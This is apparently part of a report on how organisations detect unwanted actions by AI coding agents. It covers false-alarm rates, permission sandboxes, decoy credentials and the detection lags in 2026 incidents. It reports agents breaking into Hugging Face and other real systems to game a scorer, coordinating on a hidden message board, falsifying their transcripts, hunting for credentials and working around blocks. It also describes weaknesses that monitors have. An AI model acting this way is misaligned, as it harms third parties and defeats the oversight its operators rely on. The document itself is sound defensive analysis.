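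Suppose that when one signal fires falsely, the same harmless cause also sets off the other half the time. The two would then fire together in 0.5% of ordinary sessions, or about 50 a day. If they still caught 81% of unwanted sessions, the share of true alerts would be:

0.81 / (0.81 + 50) ≈ 1.6%

The second signal has raised the share from 0.9% to 1.6%, rather than to the 45% shown in the table. A request to set up a new cloud project could easily have this effect, because an agent would naturally contact new servers, list roles, edit a workflow and add a secret to carry it out.

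A second look at the same evidence can still reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, before an action runs. A fast stage gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a slower stage reasons about the same material. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

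That is a large improvement, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push. When the user has neither given nor refused consent, a closer reading of the request cannot establish it. Asking the user could, so the user's answer is closer to an independent signal.

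Combining signals is probably most useful when their false alarms have different causes. A harmless download may trip two download rules, but it is unlikely to also make the sandbox's cloud credentials appear at an unknown address. Companies can check for overlap by counting how often two rules fire together in their own logs of ordinary sessions. If each rule fires in 1% of sessions and both fire in 0.5%, they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

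Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. Waiting may spare a harmless session from interruption, but it adds to the detection lag, and an agent can delete a database before most people would open an alert.

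### Why a baseline goes out of date

Even a carefully tested false alarm rate applies only to the agents and work in the test. One rule in the Sophos data, now more than five years old, detects a string-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language. Coding agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for harmless reasons, and Sophos has had to narrow the rule.

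A new model may solve the same task with different commands. New tools can change which servers an agent contacts, as happened when Claude Code's telemetry moved to Datadog. A month of cloud migration also produces very different activity from a month of fixing login tests. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists legitimate adaptation among the causes of false alarms, along with incomplete specifications and records that arrive late. For example, if a rule requires approval before each deployment and the approval is logged ten minutes late, an approved release looks unauthorised.

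Sometimes the change comes from the vendor. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic says this lets the agent work longer without interruption, and that customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. A company with a baseline from July could have seen longer sessions and more pushes in September even though its developers were doing the same kind of work.

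If this kind of drift raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the company in the example gets 300 false alerts a day and still averages less than one true alert.

Continuously relearning the baseline reduces false alarms, but as Axelsson noted, an attacker can gradually teach a self-learning detector that the attacker's behaviour is normal. An agent could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If it reads credential files in every session for a month, those reads become part of the baseline.

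Security teams can also exempt known agents from rules that raise many false alarms. The Hacker News suggests that they can usually do this for download and formatting rules, by checking whether the command came from a program such as claude.exe or cursor.exe, but should keep the rules about stored credentials. That division seems sensible, but an agent acting on a planted instruction still runs under claude.exe, so any exemption for the agent also applies when an attacker is steering it.

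A company could keep a separate baseline for each agent and version, and run a fixed set of routine tasks after every upgrade to see what has changed. That would catch changes in the model and its tools, but not changes in the work people give the agent.

### Replacing unusual with forbidden

The fourth view avoids much of this by using permission rules, which test whether an action is allowed rather than whether it is unusual. Someone can decide in advance what is allowed, while what counts as unusual depends on what everyone else has been doing. If an agent assigned to format code contacts an unknown server, a monitor that relies on a baseline may flag the request as unusual. But if the agent is allowed to contact only three named servers, the request breaks a rule and the connection fails.

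NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* turns this into specific controls. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and it mainly addresses prompt injection. The team considers three controls mandatory:

- **Network:** the agent cannot reach arbitrary sites, which makes it harder to send data out or give an outsider control of the machine.
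- **Files:** the agent cannot write outside its workspace, the folder that contains its project. A malicious line in a shell's start-up file, for example, would run every time the developer opened a terminal.
- **Configuration:** the agent cannot change its own settings, hooks or instruction files, even inside the workspace. The user cannot approve an exception and has to make the edit by hand.

For everything else, NVIDIA recommends layered rules. The first is a company-wide list of forbidden files that no developer can override. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, apart from the configuration files, and perform a few named operations outside it, such as reading one particular key. The system refuses any other action, including one nobody anticipated, unless the user approves that specific case. This last rule is called default-deny.

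NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits, because attackers often get around checks in the harness by using an approved tool to run a forbidden one. It also recommends running the agent and everything it starts under a separate user account, and supplying secrets without ever showing them to the agent. For instance, a proxy could add a key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox.

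In the GStack case, the agent could decrypt the browser's data because it was running as the developer, and Windows lets programs decrypt what the current user has stored. Under a separate account, the agent would have had no ready access to the developer's browser passwords. An attempt to read them would have been a clear breach, and the security team would not have needed to guess what the developer had wanted.

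A company can use refused connections as evidence if it records them. NVIDIA's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026) describes how its NemoClaw software logs each decision to allow a connection, deny it or send it to a person for approval. Each entry includes the destination, the port and the name of the program that made the request, and the name also helps with attribution. NemoClaw writes these logs locally by default, so a company should copy them somewhere that the agent cannot reach.

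Some refusals will still be false alarms, but whoever reads the log has more time to check them because the action did not happen. A false alert about a blocked upload takes a few minutes to check, and a true one can wait until morning without the data leaving.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks real but gives access to nothing useful. A company might put one in a settings file beside the project and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

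Because ordinary work hardly ever triggers it, a decoy can be valuable even if it catches few unwanted sessions. Suppose only 30% of unwanted sessions involve trying the decoy, and only one ordinary session in 100,000 does so by accident. With the same 10,000 sessions a day:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

The decoy misses most unwanted sessions, but three-quarters of its alerts are true, compared with under 1% for the monitor that catches 90% of those sessions. These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on where the company puts the decoy and how its agents behave.

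Decoys seem particularly well suited to catching agents that search for access tokens, a fault vendors have already seen. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent that hit an authentication error searched through settings and environment variables for other tokens. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had also searched for a token. A decoy token placed where these agents looked could have revealed the search as soon as the agent tried the decoy, although an agent that tried the working token first would already have done the damage.

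Some uses of a decoy key will be innocent. A security scanner may test every key it finds, and an honest agent may try the decoy because the file looks like the right place for a deployment key. An agent that only reads the file raises no alert, and neither does one that already has the developer's real credentials. Sophos notes that deception has not become a primary defence in two decades, and calls its use against autonomous AI attackers immature. But that research is mostly about wasting an outside attacker's time, which is harder than detecting that a company's own agent has tried a key.

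### What the limits cost

Written rules produce false alarms too, and under default-deny each one stops some work. *Tether* reported false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on its two sets of harmless tasks. At 5%, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would interrupt 500 of them, as many as METR's monitors would flag. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

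Vendors can make a low rate sound better than it feels. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier does real work without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure does not show that, because it doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, as in Anthropic's earlier test, then a session with 25 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal:

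1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

False alarms alone could therefore account for Gusto's figure, though the classifier has changed since that test and Gusto's sessions may be shorter. After a mistaken refusal in auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once, because it is told why the action was refused and looks for another way. Anthropic considers a sandbox safer than its classifier but more work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

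An agent can cause problems by looking for another way around an obstacle. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. A company that adds restrictions should expect its agents to meet more obstacles, and some agents to try worse workarounds. Anthropic's classifier therefore adds an instruction not to work around the block to each refusal, and passes the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

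Handing decisions to people brings back the problem Axelsson described. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

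The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. This complicates NVIDIA's guidance, which warns about this kind of habituation but also recommends fresh approval for every exception. Developers can follow both pieces of advice only if exceptions are rare, which requires somebody to write the permitted list well and keep it up to date.

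In the same study, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Using it in place of a person seems a clear improvement for routine work, but the company is then relying on a detector again, with its own detection and false alarm rates. Limits reduce the number of cases that a person or a detector has to judge, but not to zero.

### Approved services extend the agent's reach

A rule that looks narrow can still allow a great deal. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by uploading it to Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub could have allowed the upload.

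Chat services raise the same problem. While investigating an intrusion at a financial company, Sophos found malware that received commands through a Slack channel. The attacker was a person, but a misdirected agent could use the same route. Many companies would include Slack on their list of permitted sites.

Permission to run a tool can be just as broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 43% had rules that allowed a general-purpose program such as Python, which can run almost any code. Someone reading the settings might think the agent had permission for one program, when in practice it could do nearly everything the developer could.

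Better rules depend on the particular operation. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, and Tether tracks whether a file contains sensitive material before allowing an upload. Both checks require more information than a site's name, so a company that wants precise limits ends up collecting the action records needed under the second view.

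Permissions also don't stop an agent from doing bad work within its permissions, such as introducing a subtle flaw into a file it is supposed to edit. NVIDIA explicitly leaves it to the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output.

### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The studies so far use different agents, tasks and definitions of harm, so they cannot show which approach separates unwanted behaviour from ordinary work most efficiently. A fair comparison would run every monitor on the same sessions. One company could do this by collecting all the evidence from its agents' sessions over several months that include at least one change of model. One monitor would see only downstream effects, another would also see the action record, and a third would see both plus the reasoning, if the vendor agreed to supply it.

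The ordinary sessions should be a random sample of real work. Researchers could plant the unwanted ones, because waiting for real cases would take too long. *AgentSpy* (2026) shows a practical way to do this with a benchmark of 202 pairs, each combining a harmless task with a skill file that contains a malicious instruction. If the agent runs the malicious script, the script writes a particular file, so the researchers know whether the attack took place without having to infer it from the alerts.

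They would also have to decide when an attack counts. All of AgentSpy's misses were backdoors in which a script added a malicious remote to the local repository but the agent never pushed to it. No code had left the machine, so there was no downstream effect to detect. An organisation worried that a later push would leak code would count these cases as misses, but one concerned only with actual leaks might not.

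When testing a monitor, the number of ordinary sessions matters more than the number of attacks. In the example with one unwanted session in 10,000, a monitor that detects 90% of unwanted sessions would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009% for half of its alerts to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 ordinary sessions with no false alarms. METR had 120 innocent runs and Sistla and colleagues had 1,590, so neither had enough to show this. The company in the example would accumulate enough sessions in four days.

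Each monitor could then have the same limit, say ten alerts a day, and the test would compare how many planted sessions each caught within it. The results should also show how often signals fire together in ordinary sessions, and what share of alerts would be true at several assumed rates of real attacks, because planted attacks cannot show how common real ones are. If downstream effects alone caught nearly as much as the fuller records, the first view would be right for most companies. A large gap would show how much the action record and the reasoning each add.

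Testing the fourth view would also require the researchers to repeat the same tasks with broad and narrow permissions, because permissions change what the agent does as well as what a monitor sees. They would then compare how much legitimate work failed, how many approvals people had to give, and how much damage the planted attacks did before anyone responded.

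## How soon unwanted actions were noticed in 2026

Until someone runs such a comparison, the best evidence on how long detection takes comes from real incidents with reconstructed timelines. Several came to light in 2026. They apply only partly to companies that use a vendor's agent, because most of the agents were being tested by AI developers, which had the full transcripts, including the reasoning. The developers had also turned off some of their usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, using the production version of Codex's harness and instructions could cut attacks on systems outside the test to under 1% of the original rate.

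The organisations that these agents attacked are more like an ordinary customer, since they had their own logs but no transcripts. But their task was easier in one way, because they had not asked the agent to do anything, so any sign of it was unwelcome. A customer has to find an agent's bad actions among thousands that its own staff requested.

### What Hugging Face saw

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, data first leaked from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The team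 therefore noticed the attack within about 2.4 days of the first leak.

Whether the agents' actions were noticed soon enough depends on how fast the harm grew. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server about 11.5 hours after the first leak, and they downloaded private source code about 44 hours after the leak. Someone who had understood the first signals on Saturday morning could probably have prevented most of the damage.

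Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a system using a language model to sort through security data exposed the intrusion by correlating several signals. According to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, so nobody connected them while it was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

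The volume of activity probably made the attack harder to notice. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from 11 July. Most achieved nothing, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that the thousands of failures hid the path that worked. Refused requests from a role with few permissions are useful evidence when there are only a few, but thousands of failures at once can make an important success hard to find.

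By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded that autonomous agents carried out the attack. It did not know which model powered them, and considered a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed and a freely available model as possibilities. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Nothing in its disclosure suggests it suspected that the attack came from a test at an AI company.

### What OpenAI noticed

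OpenAI had several warnings before it made the connection:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents through a package repository. The first such message was two weeks old.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which is a search for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository for messages. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
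- On 5 July, an alert followed the failure of the repository the night before. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from the research systems.

The last three came from ordinary monitoring of OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure partly to OpenAI not acting on such signs. In June, for example, responders correctly identified the source of an alert but let the run continue. Even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Someone noticed the activity fairly quickly, but recognising the danger took much longer.

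The alert on 19 July fired at 12:03 UTC and led responders to begin stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, about nine days after the first leak, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also come across OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

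This match relied on credentials, a server name and an account, all details that an agent's actions leave behind. But it also required records from both companies. A customer investigating strange activity may similarly need the vendor to compare records to identify the agent responsible.

OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research and testing. OpenAI now claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning how the agents had behaved, and it did not give a false alarm rate with the claim.

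A faster alert would also have had to lead to a better response than the one in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders who are paged should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run if the alert had led to a page, but it also makes each false alarm more disruptive.

### What the transcripts added

Hugging Face could see what the agents took but had to infer why. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the tests. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as believing that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face based this on the agent's logs as well as its effects, having recovered some of the logs from an outside machine used in the attack.

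Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found a somewhat different motive. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and believed that the automatic scorer would check how they reached an answer as well as the answer itself. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

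OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Both groups of investigators had access to transcripts, so reading the reasoning did not remove all disagreement about the motive.

The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to fix the same flaws and replace the same credentials either way. It matters more to OpenAI, because OpenAI has to decide what to change in its tests and training. According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts also showed that the agents joined the attack despite realising that it was unethical and outside their task. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown this.

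Transcripts can also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may concern different records or runs. Until someone explains the difference, investigators should check important tool calls against operating-system events.

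### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure of the incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told Claude to break into a machine on a practice network and said that it had no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment, and Claude broke into real systems.

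The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic discovered it 12 to 16 weeks later. The search took about a day, and nearly all of the delay occurred because nobody had looked earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

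Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the runs. An incident confined to one run would have had a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. One of the incidents took place across four runs, and the chance of the sample including at least one of them would have been:

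1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Even a full search can miss incidents if some of the records are somewhere else. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found another batch of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. The batch showed a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, at least six months before Anthropic found it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates that the search had expanded to 481 million transcripts by the time Anthropic published its fuller assessment.

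Anthropic tried to contact the organisations affected by the first three incidents. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed the activity. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

One effect did attract attention quickly. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, without needing access to Claude's task or reasoning. But 15 real systems had already run the package, including a scanner at a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. Anthropic learned only through its own search, not from the removal, that Claude had made the package.

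From outside, all three of the first incidents would have looked like ordinary attacks. The transcripts showed important differences:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be attacking real systems, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

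SecurityWeek reports that in the January case, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems as part of the exercise, and only 1% considered that they might belong to an unrelated party. The model had also repeatedly tried to abandon the task. Largely for that reason, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others and most concerned about Mythos 5, a ranking that the effects alone would not have supported.

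Even so, Anthropic does not take the models' stated beliefs at face value. It suspects that some models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. To investigate, it is rerunning the models in modified environments and examining their internal states.

### Medicare and the Philadelphia police

Two other incidents that summer also took weeks to notice. OpenAI learned in August of an incident on 18 June involving the Australian Medicare portal, six to eleven weeks after it happened. A false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July came to light on 28 September. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions*, is another of these retrospective investigations.

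When an AI agent sends a false tip to the police, the tip may look much like one from a mistaken or malicious person.

### The lags compared

The dates published for several incidents give only the month, so some of these lags are ranges or minimums.

| Incident | Date of action | First known signal or discovery | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious package on PyPI | Between April and July | PyPI's automatic systems removed it | About 1 hour |
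| Agents take control of OpenAI's package repository | 26 June | OpenAI's port-sweep alert on 27 June | About 1 day, but 9 days until responders found the full extent |
| Attack on Hugging Face, noticed by Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Correlated security signals | At most 2.4 days |
| The same attack, traced by OpenAI to its agents | 11–13 July | Internal alert on 19 July, then matching records on 20 July | About 9 days |
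| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Discovery on 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic's transcript search in July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Search of a batch it had first missed | At least 6 months |

Several of these delays are longer than a customer's logs may be kept. A company that learns of an incident more than six months later may no longer find it in GitHub's audit log and would have to rely on its own copy, if it saved one.

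### Was the problem missing evidence or unread evidence?

Hugging Face and PyPI stopped harmful activity without seeing the agents' reasoning. Effects also triggered OpenAI's alerts and the first alarm in the ROME case. Anthropic had the transcripts of its earliest incidents for months without discovering the incidents. On this evidence, an organisation that reads its logs can notice an attack sooner than a developer that has the agent's reasoning but does not search it.

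However, the attack on Hugging Face was unusually noisy, and Hugging Face already had an automated system for sorting alerts. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, even though Claude had broken in using basic methods. The table also makes every approach look better than it is, because it cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed.

Supporters of access to the reasoning can reply that the transcripts revealed the incidents quickly once Anthropic searched them, and that real-time monitoring could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic now has a classifier for its internal tests that looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. The detection lag should be close to zero for the cases it recognises.

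But a transcript contains tool calls as well as reasoning, and these incidents do not show how much each contributed to detection. An agent needs a tool call to reach the internet, so Anthropic might have found the same break-ins by searching the tool calls alone. OpenAI has some evidence that checking tool calls can catch dangerous actions. Codex has an auto-review mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Customers can turn the mode on, so they may be able to get much of the benefit without seeing the reasoning. OpenAI's report does not give the false alarm rate for this test.

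The cases are therefore at least as good a reason to record an agent's actions where they occur as to seek access to its reasoning. The reasoning was more clearly useful after an unwanted action had been noticed, for judging what the agent knew and what the developers should change.

These incidents also complicate the argument for relying on limits. Both developers had intended their test environments to prevent this kind of access, but OpenAI's had an unknown flaw and the one Anthropic used was misconfigured. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. According to noze, a configuration error at Hugging Face had given one shared account far too much access. Limits could still have reduced the damage there during the two days before anyone responded, but Hugging Face would still have needed to notice the intruder.

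A search of old transcripts can tolerate more false alarms than live monitoring because checking them doesn't interrupt any agent's work. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would produce about 141 false flags alongside the six runs it was looking for. A small team could check those in a few days. But the search finds harm only after it has happened. A customer that saves its agents' session files could run a similar search whenever a vendor reports a new kind of failure, and use live alerts for the actions that would do the most damage.

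### What better lag data would include

To compare the four views, investigators would need more than a single discovery date. They would need to know when the action began, when the first automatic signal appeared, when a person looked at that signal, when someone recognised the action as unwanted, when they traced it to an agent, and when the harm stopped. In OpenAI's June incident, for example, the first signal appeared after about a day, but the full extent became clear only after nine. A better decision about the first alert would have helped more there than better sensors.

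Investigators would also need to work out when each kind of record first contained enough evidence to reveal the incident, whether or not anyone read it. OpenAI's claim about its current monitor is one such estimate, for a system that reads reasoning and actions together. Equivalent estimates for the tool calls alone and for Hugging Face's logs alone would show how much sooner each additional layer could have revealed the incident at the same false alarm rate.

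Planted incidents would help measure how many unwanted actions go unnoticed, which real incidents cannot do. Suppose a company plants ten unwanted actions and its monitor finds four within an hour but never finds the other six. The average lag for the detected actions would be less than an hour, even though the monitor missed most of the planted actions. Reporting the share detected within an hour, a day and a week would be more informative.

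METR may provide some of this information. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Its own investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is initially planned for eight weeks. METR has broad access to transcripts and staff, so it is well placed to establish when the evidence became available and why nobody acted on it.

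The largest gap is in data from ordinary customers. Their agents usually have valid credentials and a legitimate task, and much of the harm may happen faster than in the attack on Hugging Face. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so noticing it after a minute would have been too late to prevent it. Customers' incident records should therefore include both how quickly someone noticed and how quickly the damage became hard to undo.
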